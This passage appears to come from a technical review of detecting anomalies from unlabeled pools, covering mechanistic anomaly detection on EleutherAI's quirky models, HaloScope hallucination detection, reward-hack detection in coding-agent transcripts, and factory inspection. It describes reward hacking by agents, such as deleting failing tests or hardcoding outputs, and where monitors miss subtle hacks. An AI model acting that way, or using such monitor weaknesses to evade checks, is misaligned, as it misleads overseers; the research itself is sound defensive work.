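QUE leads the best per-example detector by 0.084 on Mistral and by 0.029 on Llama. But EleutherAI, in an earlier report with exactly the same QUE results for Mistral, gives the Mahalanobis distance 0.871 instead of 0.816. The higher figure comes from combining the scores of all layers, which is also how QUE reached 0.936, and both figures average the same nine datasets. The later paper lists no combined scores for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, so its 0.816 must have been calculated some other way. The fairer estimate of the pool's advantage on Mistral is therefore 0.936 − 0.871, or about 0.065. (The 0.852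 for probe shifts also includes a tenth dataset, squaring, on which there is no QUE result for Mistral. Without squaring it is 0.838.)

The likelihood ratio and the mixture have a similar mismatch, because the dataset tables give their results only for single layers. Averaging each method's results over single layers and the nine datasets makes them comparable. QUE then scores about 0.81, the likelihood ratio 0.75, and the two per-example scores on activations 0.75 or 0.76. The likelihood ratio therefore did no better than the per-example scores, even though it used the whole pool. The mixture scores lower still in the table, but it has no results for multiplication and modular addition, which are both easy. On the seven datasets they share, the mixture and the likelihood ratio score almost the same.

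In theory, the likelihood ratio should have done well, because it is Blanchard and colleagues' density ratio with a Gaussian approximating each density. But a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million separate entries, and there were fewer examples than dimensions. To compute the ratio, Johnston and colleagues had to discard every direction in which the trusted set didn't vary, which could easily remove part of a shift that only anomalies show. QUE also needs the trusted covariance, but from the pool it mainly needs the few directions with the most variance, which are easier to estimate. The mixture starts from the same point as the likelihood ratio, and if that point is poor, refitting may not correct it.

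### Where the pool helped

The averages also combine datasets where detection is trivial with others where it is nearly impossible. This table compares the Mahalanobis distance with QUE on activations, combining all layers for both. The Mahalanobis figures for Mistral come from EleutherAI's earlier report.

| Dataset | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, QUE | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, QUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
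| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | | | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| Language inference | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
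| Science questions | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.365 | 0.386 |

QUE did at least as well as the Mahalanobis distance on every dataset with both models. On arithmetic it had almost no room to improve. About nine-tenths of its gain on Mistral came from sentiment and language inference, and half of its gain on Llama came from sentiment alone. The average advantage of 0.065 therefore reflects a very large effect on two datasets and hardly any effect on the other seven.

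The sentiment task on Mistral is the best case for pooling. In EleutherAI's plots of the activations, normal and anomalous examples didn't separate at all in a middle layer and separated only a little in a late one. QUE scored 0.746 on average with a single layer and 0.975 with the layers combined, whereas the Mahalanobis distance rose only from 0.607 to 0.687.

EleutherAI got part of this gain without a pool by measuring the Mahalanobis distance along only a few top principal components, which removes noise from irrelevant directions. This raised the scores for sentiment to 0.760 and language inference to 0.673, but lowered hemisphere from 0.988 to 0.754. Without a pool, EleutherAI had no way to know which directions to keep.

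On language inference, the choice of features mattered more than whether the detector used a pool. The local outlier factor on attributions, examining one example at a time, scored 0.957 on Mistral, far above QUE's 0.814 on activations. On sentiment, the same attribution detector scored 0.432, worse than guessing. With probe shifts as features, QUE, which uses the pool, averaged 0.860, barely above the local outlier factor's 0.853. EleutherAI concluded that none of its attribution-based methods consistently beat detectors that look only at activations, and that simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't help.

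### Flagging right answers

A useful detector must catch the faulty rule even when the rule gives the right answer. Johnston and colleagues checked this by separating the test questions on which Alice and Bob agree from those on which they disagree. With QUE on Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.926 where they agree and 0.964 where they disagree, so the detector wasn't merely finding wrong answers.

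Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, so it behaved much the same for Alice-like and Bob-like names, yet QUE and the Mahalanobis distance both separated the names perfectly. The model evidently represented a difference between the two kinds of name that had little effect on its answers. In the other datasets, a detector might also be picking up this difference rather than the computation that applies the faulty rule. That would still catch Bob, but a real model with a faulty rule might have no such label to detect.

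Llama likewise failed to learn the faulty behavior for science questions, hemisphere and language inference. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded failures of this kind, but the averages of 0.936 and 0.791 match their tables only if these cases are included. Without them, Llama's averages are much higher than the published ones, at 0.90 for QUE and 0.86 for the best per-example detector, and the gap between the two widens from 0.029 to almost 0.05.

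Even so, Llama learned the rules for population and sentiment, and most detectors did poorly on both. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that Llama was less confident than Mistral in Bob's answers and leaned more toward the truth, but was "still unambiguously quirky". The team took this as evidence that a model can develop anomalous behavior that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. They found the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

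### How far apart Alice and Bob must be

The best predictor of success was how far apart a layer's activations were for the two kinds of name. The researchers measured this by

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ)

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the two mean activations, and Σ is the covariance of all the test activations together, so its trace is their total variance. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. Science questions were the main exception. Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's, which fits its lower scores.

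Those two values are close to what the worked Gaussian model predicts. If the activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions and half the test examples are anomalous, an S of 0.01 corresponds to a shift Δ of about 6.4 standard deviations, which gives the Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of only 0.63. An S of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about 20 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.999. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the close match may be partly luck. But it suggests that the per-example detectors failed because, as explained earlier, noise from thousands of irrelevant directions hides a moderate shift.

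In the same model, a pool of 1,000 examples would be enough to detect even the shift of 6.4 with an AUROC above 0.999. QUE scored far below this on many of the difficult datasets. Either the shifts there were much smaller, or something the Gaussian model leaves out, such as unreliable whitening or harmless variation in the pool, made detection harder.

Better scoring of single examples seems unlikely to help much. Across datasets and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on activations correlated at 0.97. EleutherAI also tried a normalizing flow, a trained function that maps activations to a simpler distribution, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, with only a few active at once. Both performed about as well as the plain Mahalanobis distance.

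### Half the pool may be anomalous

The test favored detection from a pool in one important respect, because anomalies were common. SPECTRE was designed for rare anomalies and no trusted set, and Johnston and colleagues say that both assumptions are "flipped" in their experiments. They don't give the exact share of anomalies, but the test set contains both Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. If the two are equally common, the anomaly share ε is 50%, compared with 5% in the worked example and far less in most of the situations safety researchers worry about.

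The anomalous share of the pool, ε, matters a great deal because of the threshold in the worked model. In a pool of 1,000 examples with 4,096 dimensions, εΔ² must exceed √(4,096/1,000) ≈ 2.0. If half the pool is anomalous, a shift Δ of about 2 standard deviations is enough. Scoring by the Mahalanobis distance would be barely better than chance for such a shift, with an AUROC of 0.51. If 1% of the pool is anomalous, the shift has to exceed 14 standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance already has an AUROC of 0.94 for a shift that large, so using the pool adds little.

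The gains that QUE achieved here are therefore unlikely for a model that misbehaves once in a hundred answers, unless the pool is much larger. EleutherAI did not report how the comparison changes as the share of Bob-like prompts falls, although the existing datasets could be used to test this.

### When hard questions look like anomalies

The test was harsh in another respect, because all the trusted questions were easy and all the test questions were hard, so even normal test examples differed from the trusted set. This shift is harmless, like the new topic that made the top eigenvector misleading in the worked model.

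EleutherAI's plots for the population dataset on Mistral show both kinds of difference. In the activations of layer 16, the top principal component separates anomalous examples from normal ones. The second component separates normal test examples from trusted ones, and EleutherAI suggests that it may track the size of the city. The faulty rule happened to produce the larger variation, and QUE scored 1.000. If city size had produced more variation, the top component would have separated small cities from large ones.

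A harmless shift can add more to the pool's variance than a larger anomalous one, because it affects every example while the anomalies are only part of the pool. Suppose that hard questions move every test example by a distance h in one direction, and the faulty rule moves a share ε of them by Δ in another. The harmless shift then adds h² to the pool's variance around the trusted mean, and the anomalies add εΔ². If half the pool is anomalous, the harmless shift adds more once h exceeds 0.71Δ, but if only 1% is anomalous, the threshold falls to 0.1Δ.

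Measuring the variance from the pool's own mean removes a shift that is the same for every example, but it doesn't remove the differences among hard questions. Even a detector that finds the right direction can fail, because scores such as QUE square the distance from the trusted mean. Suppose the trusted mean is at 0, hard questions move normal examples to −3 along that direction, and the faulty rule then adds 4, which puts the anomalies at +1. Their squared distance is 1, while that of normal examples is 9, so the detector scores the normal examples as more anomalous.

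Something similar probably happened with the science questions. The right answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues had not intended this imbalance, but kept the dataset to see how the detectors would perform on it. When Alice and Bob disagree on a hard question, Alice's normal answer is almost certainly "false", which is rare in the trusted examples, and Bob's anomalous answer is "true", as in nearly all of them.

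On those disagreements alone, EleutherAI reports an AUROC of 0.88 for QUE, 0.42 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations, and 0.08 for one of the probe detectors, which ranked nearly all of them backwards. The pool seems to have given QUE a direction that distinguished Bob from Alice despite the reversed answers, but the likelihood ratio used the same pool and scored only 0.11 at its chosen layer.

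The population dataset had an equally extreme imbalance. All of Alice's easy questions had the answer "true" and none of her hard ones did. Yet on Mistral, nearly every detector based on activations scored close to 1, with or without the pool. So a large harmless shift doesn't always prevent detection. Detection depends on how the shift's direction and size compare with those of the faulty rule, which an overseer without labels can't observe in advance.

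AUROC also doesn't measure how well a particular cutoff works. Mallen and colleagues point out that an overseer needs a cutoff to use a detector, and that one chosen on easy questions may not suit hard ones. In the Gaussian model with 4,096 dimensions, suppose the cutoff for the Mahalanobis distance flags 5% of trusted examples. If hard questions move normal examples by 15 standard deviations, the same cutoff will flag about 79% of those examples. The AUROC could still be excellent if the anomalies lie even farther out.

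It is not entirely clear which pool the detector saw in the Llama experiments. Johnston and colleagues describe it as the hard test set, as does EleutherAI's first report. But *MAD research update 2*, which covers Llama, says that QUE had access to easy normal and easy quirky examples. If so, the detector learned its directions from one pool and applied them to another, and its scores on Llama may be low partly because the faulty rule shifts the activations differently on hard questions than on easy ones.

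### A conjecture about the number of modes

EleutherAI conjectures that a pool helps when there are few modes and may not help when there are more modes than anomalies. Since Bob follows a single strategy in each dataset, EleutherAI expected the pool to help in its experiments. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* later similarly attributed its own gains from pooling partly to mechanisms that several anomalies share.

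We can't confirm this conjecture with the quirky models, because the researchers fine-tuned each one on a single dataset with one faulty rule and never varied the number of modes. QUE's lead over the Mahalanobis distance is what we would expect with one mode, but we can't infer from it how quickly the lead would shrink with ten or a hundred. Comparing datasets doesn't help either. Arithmetic and sentiment each have one rule, yet the pool added nothing for arithmetic and a great deal for sentiment.

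A direct test would give each Bob-like name its own rule and keep the total number of anomalies fixed. The Gaussian model gives a rough estimate of the result. If half of a pool of 1,000 examples is anomalous, with a shift of 6.4 standard deviations, and the anomalies are split equally among K modes in perpendicular directions, each mode adds a variance of about 20/K. This falls below the threshold of 2.0 once K exceeds ten. With eleven modes, each would still have about 45 examples, so by this estimate the top eigenvectors would stop revealing the modes long before every anomaly had its own mode.

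## Unlabeled answers from deployed language models: hallucinations and reward hacking

In the backdoor experiments, an attacker planted the anomalies, and researchers trained them into EleutherAI's quirky models. Deployed language models also give bad answers that nobody planned. Some are hallucinations, which sound plausible but are false. Others come from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. A company with many users quickly collects a large pool of answers, but nobody has labeled the bad ones.

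These anomalies may not share a mechanism. For example, one false answer might come from a popular misconception and another from a misreading of the passage it is supposed to be about.

### Sorting answers without labels

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, train a hallucination detector on a pool of unlabeled answers. Their method has six steps:

1. Run each question and its answer through the model, and record the representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) at one layer.
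2. Subtract the pool's average from each representation to get a vector f.
3. Find the pool's top k singular vectors v₁, …, v_k.
4. Score each answer by its squared positions along these directions, (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ(fᵀvⱼ)², where σⱼ is the singular value of direction j.
5. Treat answers that score above a cutoff as probably false and the rest as probably true.
6. Train a small neural network to tell the two sets apart.

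The first four steps resemble the spectral signature defense but use several directions instead of one. After step 6, the detector can score new answers one at a time, so it needs the pool only for training.

HaloScope has no trusted set, so it relies on hallucinations being a minority. Suppose true and false answers form two equally wide clouds whose means lie Δ apart along the top direction. If 30% of the answers are false, their mean lies 0.7Δ from the pool's average, and the mean of the true answers lies 0.3Δ from it. At 50% the two distances are equal, so the score doesn't separate the groups, and above 50% true answers rank as more suspicious than false ones.

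The method uses some labels too. Du and colleagues used 100 labeled answers from each dataset to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cutoff.

### How much the pool adds

Du and colleagues simulated a deployed model's pool of answers using questions from four benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite misconceptions, and TriviaQA has 9,960 trivia questions. CoQA has 7,983 questions and TyDiQA-GP has 3,696, each about a given passage. They used a quarter of each set for testing. They counted an answer as true if its similarity to a reference answer, measured automatically, exceeded 0.5.

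The table gives AUROCs for answers by Llama 2 7B. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model, and self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy compares the meaning of ten answers to the same question, while lexical similarity compares their wording. Contrast-consistent search trains a classifier to give a statement and its negation opposite truth values. The version in the table was trained on the same unlabeled answers as HaloScope.

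| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.785 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.460 | 0.554 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.557 | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.444 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |

HaloScope led on all four datasets, but by less than 0.02 on TriviaQA and CoQA. On TruthfulQA, its score was close to the 0.810 of a classifier trained on fully labeled answers. It also led with a second model, OPT 6.7B, and on two other tasks, text continuation and summarization.

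The table doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because most of the rivals use different evidence, such as word probabilities or repeated answers. None of them scores each answer on its own from the same representations, as EleutherAI's per-example detectors did. In a closer test, Du and colleagues split the pool with three of the rival scores instead of their own, then trained the same kind of classifier on the result. On TruthfulQA, this raised semantic entropy's result from 0.622 to 0.660. Across the three scores and two datasets, all six gains were small, from 0.01 to 0.04. Part of the gain may come from the representations themselves, which semantic entropy alone doesn't use.

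Pool size mattered surprisingly little. The AUROC was 0.733 with 100 TruthfulQA answers, 0.730 with 400, and 0.786 with all 512. The test set had only about 200 questions, so a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

The choice of layer mattered much more. Summing HaloScope's scores across all layers lowered its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.786 to 0.658, while QUE did better on the quirky models with all layers combined. One likely reason is that HaloScope doesn't whiten its data, so in many layers its top directions may reflect an answer's topic or wording rather than its truth. The labeled answers let Du and colleagues pick a layer where the top directions happen to be useful.

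### What the error bound depends on

Earlier in 2024, *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proved error bounds for SAL, a related method for detecting images of unfamiliar kinds. Unlike HaloScope, SAL has a trusted set, made up of labeled normal images.

SAL first trains an image classifier on the trusted set. For each image in the pool, it computes a gradient, showing how training on that image would change the classifier's parameters. It subtracts the trusted images' average gradient from each of these gradients and finds the top singular vector of the results. Images whose gradients lie far along this vector become candidate anomalies, and SAL trains a second classifier to distinguish them from the trusted images.

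Let m be the size of the trusted set, n that of the pool, and d the number of parameters. Leaving out constants and a minor term, the bounds for the first stage are

missed anomalies ≲ δ + (1/ε) · [√(d/m) + √(d/((1 − ε)n))]

false alarms ≲ (1/T) · [R + √(d/m) + √(d/((1 − ε)n))]

Here T is the cutoff, and R is the lowest average loss that any classifier of the chosen type could achieve on normal images. With large modern networks, R is usually close to zero.

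Because of the factor 1/ε, anomalies that are ten times rarer require a pool a hundred times larger, as in the worked Gaussian model. Here the trusted set must also be a hundred times larger.

The remaining term, δ, doesn't shrink with more data. It disappears if the pool's average gradient differs enough from that of the trusted set. When R is close to zero, the difference has to be at least about √ε. But anomalies make up only a share ε of the pool, so if their average gradient lies a distance g from the normal one, the pool's average moves by only about εg. The condition is therefore roughly

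εg² ≥ 1

This condition has the same form as those in the worked model and in Tran and colleagues' lemma, but with gradients instead of representations. As in the worked model, each of K equal modes in perpendicular directions would have to lie √K times farther out.

These bounds don't cover HaloScope, which has no trusted set and uses representations instead of gradients.

### Known and unknown kinds of image

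SAL's experiments give a much clearer comparison with per-example detection. The normal images came from the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, and 10% of the pool came from a different collection, such as photographs of textures or house numbers. SAL's AUROC averaged 0.995 over five such collections, compared with 0.820 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.878 for the best detector without a pool.

SAL did this even though its first stage was inaccurate. With textures as the anomalies, the first stage missed 30% of them and wrongly selected 3.7% of the normal images. Because normal images were nine times as common, about a third of the candidates were normal. The second classifier still reached 0.987, so a pool can evidently be useful even if the detector can't sort it very well.

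In these tests, however, the pool contained anomalies from the same collection as the test set. Du and colleagues also tested SAL on anomalies from five collections absent from the pool, using CIFAR-10 as the normal data and miscellaneous images as the pool's anomalies. SAL's average AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.998 when the pool included the collection being tested. The best detector without a pool, which had twice as many labeled normal images, scored 0.980. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of normal images, SAL still missed fewer anomalies than that detector, 7.5% compared with 10.3%. So most of the pool's advantage came from containing the same kind of anomaly as the test set.

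HaloScope's test of transfer was easier because the detector still learned from the new dataset. Du and colleagues applied directions from TriviaQA to TruthfulQA, but then trained the classifier on a pool of unlabeled TruthfulQA answers. The AUROC was 0.763, compared with 0.786 when the directions also came from TruthfulQA.

### Later tests of HaloScope

*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication of HaloScope, and its team includes two of HaloScope's three authors. They reran HaloScope on newer models and proposed an improvement, TSV, which uses a few labels. TSV is a single vector that they add to the model's internal state after it has answered. They train the vector on 32 labeled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each other dataset, so that true and false answers move into separate clusters. The detector then labels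 the unlabeled pool, and training continues with the 128 answers it is most confident about.

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. SciQ contains science questions, and NQ Open contains questions that people typed into Google.

| Dataset | Perplexity | HaloScope | TSV, labels only | TSV, labels and pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.714 | 0.706 | 0.809 | 0.842 |
| TriviaQA | 0.763 | 0.762 | 0.808 | 0.840 |
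| SciQ | 0.526 | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| NQ Open | 0.503 | 0.627 | 0.712 | 0.761 |

HaloScope no longer has an advantage over perplexity, which needs no pool, on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, but its advantage remains large on the other two datasets. A few dozen labels helped more than the whole unlabeled pool. Adding the pool to those labels raised the AUROC by another 0.03 to 0.05, similar to the gains from HaloScope's classifier when the pool was split using other scores.

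In a stricter test of transfer, Park and colleagues trained the TSV detector on TruthfulQA and applied it unchanged to TriviaQA, where it scored 0.798, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained on TriviaQA. This suggests that false answers in the two datasets produce partly similar internal states in the model. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, though, so the result may not extend to summaries or code.

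Hallucination detectors may be picking up the length of answers rather than their falsehood. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length was about as good a sign of hallucination as several sophisticated detectors. A detector's score also depends heavily on how researchers decide which answers are false. EigenScore, which looks for inconsistency in the representations of repeated answers, scored 0.873 on one dataset when the labels came from word overlap with a reference answer. It scored only 0.669 when the labels came from a language model, whose judgments agree better with those of humans. *The Illusion of Progress* doesn't test HaloScope, but HaloScope's labels also came from similarity to a reference answer, and its top directions could easily track length.

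The most direct contradiction comes from *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which compared 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains the correct answer, so a detector can score well by comparing the wording of the model's answer with the prompt. On the two datasets where models answered freely, every detector that needs no labels, including HaloScope, scored near chance. Supervised classifiers reached 0.91 on HaluBench, one of these two datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on the other.

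This is weaker evidence against HaloScope than it seems. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaloScope as scoring reconstruction error, the part of a representation that lies outside the top directions, but the original method scores the part inside them. If two representations have the same length, the one with the larger part inside has the smaller part outside, so the two scores can rank answers in opposite orders. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's HaluBench sample is also half true and half false, the mix at which distance from the pool's average is least informative. But a user wouldn't know the mix in advance, so a failure at that mix would still matter.

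In *SpanUQ* (2026), a baseline called HaloScope averaged 0.820, slightly better than a method that compares several sampled answers. But this baseline is a logistic regression trained on about 17,000 labeled examples, so its score is little evidence of how well learning works without labels.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors, including HaloScope, on 17 datasets under the same conditions. It found that a detector's success depended on the task and the model, and that access to a model's internals raised the best achievable scores but did not reliably improve results. The 2024 figures are therefore best read as results for particular models and question sets.

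### Judging code one transcript at a time or in groups

A language model can also read a group of outputs without turning them into vectors. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tried this on transcripts of coding agents. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts with about 26 turns each. The agent works honestly in 249 of them and hacks its reward in the other 268, for instance by deleting a failing test or returning memorized outputs for the known test inputs.

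These hacks are not truly natural, because Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write a realistic conversation around each assigned type of hack, with 54 types in all. Three engineers then reviewed the results.

Six language models judged the transcripts one at a time or in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with a "detection rate" of 45% on single transcripts and 63% in groups. This rate is a macro F1 score, not the share of hacks caught. It averages a score for recognizing hacks and a score for recognizing honest work. Each combines the share of such cases found with the share of such verdicts that were right.

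On the full set of transcripts, random guessing would score about 50%, and labeling every transcript honest would score about 33%. A judge that raised no false alarms would score 45% if it caught only about 12% of the hacks, and 63% if it caught about 35%. The best judge was therefore poor on single transcripts and still missed many hacks in groups.

Judges can do much better when the hacks are more obvious. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on by editing the test files or hardcoding the test cases. They found a language-model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. Deshpande and colleagues, by contrast, had instructed Claude to keep the hacks subtle.

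### Why a group helps a reader

The mix of honest and hacking transcripts within a group had the opposite effect from the mix in pooled vectors. Deshpande and colleagues varied the honest share from 25% to 90% and measured how well judges identified the type of hack they had noticed. Every judge did better as the honest share rose. A group of ten transcripts that is 90% honest contains only one hack, so no other hack in the group can share its mechanism. The honest transcripts must therefore help, perhaps by showing the judge what ordinary work looks like.

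The instructions may explain part of the gain. In the detection prompt they print, Deshpande and colleagues ask the judge to compare several transcripts and identify outliers, which a judge can't do with only one transcript. The instruction also doesn't suit a group in which three-quarters of the transcripts are hacks, because the hacks aren't outliers there.

Seeing transcripts in a group may also simply make a cautious judge more willing to flag hacks. On single transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. In groups of ten, it improved by 34 percentage points, more than any other judge. Such a judge's F1 score rises if it merely flags transcripts on weaker evidence, even if it is no better at telling hacks from honest work. AUROC would separate the two explanations, but Deshpande and colleagues don't report it, although the judges gave a confidence for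 each verdict.

HaloScope and SAL can combine thousands of examples and need no description of what is wrong, but the anomalies must push the vectors in a few common directions. A language model that reads a group of transcripts can catch a hack that occurs only once, but the prompt has to explain what reward hacking is. The group also has to fit in the model's context window, so Deshpande and colleagues stopped at ten transcripts.

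The judges had no training examples from TRACE and didn't see its list of hack types, so in one sense every type was new to them. But their prompt mentioned a few examples, including changing tests and hardcoding outputs. Judges scored between 0.6 and 0.95 at identifying hacks in categories like these, and between 0 and 0.4 on others, such as leaked information and superficial changes of style, which the prompt didn't mention. Deshpande and colleagues say the second group is harder because it requires deeper understanding, but the examples in the prompt could explain some of the difference.

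## Repeated factory defects that pass as normal

In the cases so far, a pool helped most when the anomalies had something in common. In factory inspection, that similarity can make them harder to detect. Some inspection methods work from a batch of unlabeled product photographs with no trusted set, so they treat whatever is common in the batch as normal, including any defect that recurs often enough.

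### Comparing each product with the rest of the batch

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MuSc*, score the photographs in a batch against one another:

1. Divide each photograph into 1,369 small patches and use a pretrained vision model to turn each patch into a vector.
2. For each patch, find the most similar patch in every other photograph and record the distance.
3. Average the smallest 30% of these distances to get the patch's score.
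4. Give the photograph the score of its most anomalous patch, then adjust this toward the scores of the photographs most like it.

A good patch has close matches in many of the other photographs, while a scratch usually has few, because scratches differ from one another. The method can work even when many products in a batch are defective, since most of a defective product still looks normal. In MVTec AD, a standard benchmark with fifteen kinds of object and surface, 97.26% of the pixels in the test images are normal.

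MuSc reached an AUROC of 0.978 on this benchmark. Li and colleagues also tried comparing each photograph only with trusted ones, which gave 0.927 with one trusted photograph, 0.973 with eight, 0.980 with sixteen and 0.995 with the full training set. A batch of 42 to 167 unlabeled photographs thus performed about as well as eight to sixteen trusted ones. Using the batch and the full trusted set together gave 0.984, lower than the trusted set alone. Part of that gap may come from the way the two versions combine distances, but defects in the batch can also match one another.

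### The upside-down nuts

In MVTec AD, 23 of the metal nut test images, about 20%, show the nut upside down. A patch from one of these nuts has close matches in the other 22 images. MuSc averages the 34 smallest distances for this product, so nearly two-thirds of them can come from other flipped nuts. If it averaged only the smallest 10% of distances, all of them could come from flipped nuts.

Le-Gia and Ahn (2025), in *On the Problem of Consistent Anomalies in Zero-Shot Industrial Anomaly Detection*, call such repeated defects consistent anomalies. They found that MuSc mostly highlighted the edges of the flipped nuts. Li and colleagues had written that their method could mark the whole flipped nut, but in their table its pixel F1 score for this product is only 0.463. (Pixel F1 combines the share of defective pixels that a detector marks with the share of marked pixels that are defective.)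 The AUROC for whole photographs was still 0.963, because one suspicious patch is enough to give a photograph a high score.

Li and colleagues tried to catch repeated defects by ignoring each patch's closest matches, but leaving out the closest 10% lowered the AUROC across the benchmark from 0.978 to 0.971. Some good patches also have few close matches, and ignoring those matches removed the evidence that the patches were normal.

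### Five outliers that mask one another

Outliers that lie close together make one another look ordinary under any score based on near neighbors in the pool. Statisticians call this masking. One such score is the local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in 2000 and EleutherAI used on language models. It is about 1 for ordinary points and much higher for isolated ones.

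If 21 normal measurements fall at the whole numbers from 0 to 20 and k is 3, a single outlier at 50 has 20, 19 and 18 as its nearest neighbors and scores 13.4. If four more outliers appear at 51, 52, 53 and 54, each outlier has three neighbors within a distance of 3, just as each normal point does.

| Pool and neighbors | Outliers' scores | Normal points' scores |
|---|---|---|
| One outlier, k = 3 | 13.4 | 0.94 to 1.07 |
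| Five outliers, k = 3 | 0.98 to 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.07 |
| Five outliers, k = 5 | 2.5 | 0.94 to 1.13 |
| Five outliers, k = 3, neighbors from normal points only | 13.4 to 15.2 | 0.94 to 1.07 |

With k = 3, the five outliers are indistinguishable from normal points. With k = 5, each outlier has only four others nearby, so its fifth neighbor is a normal point at least 30 away. An inspector who knows that the pool contains at most five outliers can therefore choose a large enough k. In the last row, the 21 normal points serve as a trusted set, so the number of outliers no longer matters. EleutherAI also took its neighbors from a trusted set, so masking can't explain its detectors' failures.

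Outliers also distort distance from the pool's mean. The outlier at 50 lies 6.6 standard deviations from the mean of the normal points alone, but only 1.8 from the mean of the whole pool of 26, because the outliers raise the mean from 10 to 18 and the standard deviation from 6 to 17. SPECTRE's robust estimation can limit this distortion without clean data.

*Outlyingness Scores with Cluster Catch Digraphs* (2025) proposes a score that adds up the influence a point receives from the rest of its cluster, and reports that the score is robust to masking. In the example, a point in a cluster of five should receive less influence than one in a cluster of 21. The score presumably works only when outliers form smaller clusters than normal points.

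### Finding groups that match too well

Le-Gia and Ahn's detector, CoDeGraph, looks for patches whose close matches run out abruptly. List a patch's distances to the other photographs from smallest to largest. For a good patch, they grow slowly. If the chance that a photograph contains a match within a small distance y is proportional to y^c, then the logarithm of the ratio between distance i + 1 and distance i averages

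1/(c · i)

With c = 10, the 23rd distance is typically only about half a percent larger than the 22nd. But for a patch from a flipped nut, the 22nd match is the last of the other flipped nuts and the 23rd is an ordinary nut, so the distance jumps. The formula assumes that patches are independent, which isn't true of neighboring patches, but Le-Gia and Ahn found both the gradual increase and the jump in photographs of cables.

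They measure the jump by the endurance ratio,

(distance to match i) / (distance to match ω)

where match ω is a reference point further down the list, set at 30% of the batch. For the nuts this is about the 34th match. With c = 10, a good patch's tenth match would have a ratio of about 0.88. If a patch from a flipped nut lies 1 unit from other flipped nuts and 3 units from ordinary ones, its ratio is only 0.33.

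CoDeGraph then works as follows:

1. Compute the ratio for every pairing of a patch with another photograph, adjusted slightly to favor patches that are far from their matches.
2. Starting with the lowest ratios, link the two photographs in each pairing until 95% of photographs have at least one link.
3. Divide the photographs into groups that have many links among themselves.
4. Flag any group whose density of links is far above that of the other groups.
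5. Recompute all scores without the flagged group. Find the patches in the group whose scores rise more than those of 99% of patches outside it, and stop using them as matches.
6. Score every patch again, averaging the smallest 10% of its distances.

For the metal nuts, one exceptionally dense group contained the photographs of all 23 flipped nuts. Step 5 can keep the good patches in these photographs because those patches have plenty of matches elsewhere. Photographs of screws also formed groups, but none was dense enough for CoDeGraph to flag.

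### Results with and without repeated defects

Le-Gia and Ahn separated the three MVTec AD products whose defects often repeat (cables, metal nuts and pills) from the other twelve. They ran MuSc with its usual 30% of distances and with the 10% that CoDeGraph uses. Each table cell gives the image-level AUROC, then the pixel-level F1.

| Products | MuSc, 30% | MuSc, 10% | CoDeGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
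| Three with repeated defects | 0.972, 0.589 | 0.941, 0.516 | 0.985, 0.738 |
| Twelve others | 0.980, 0.637 | 0.983, 0.649 | 0.983, 0.651 |

CoDeGraph's advantage comes almost entirely from the three products with repeated defects. It stopped using 6.9% of patches as matches on those products, compared with only 0.3% on the other twelve. About two-fifths of the patches excluded on the three products were normal, but losing these did little harm because normal patches have many other matches.

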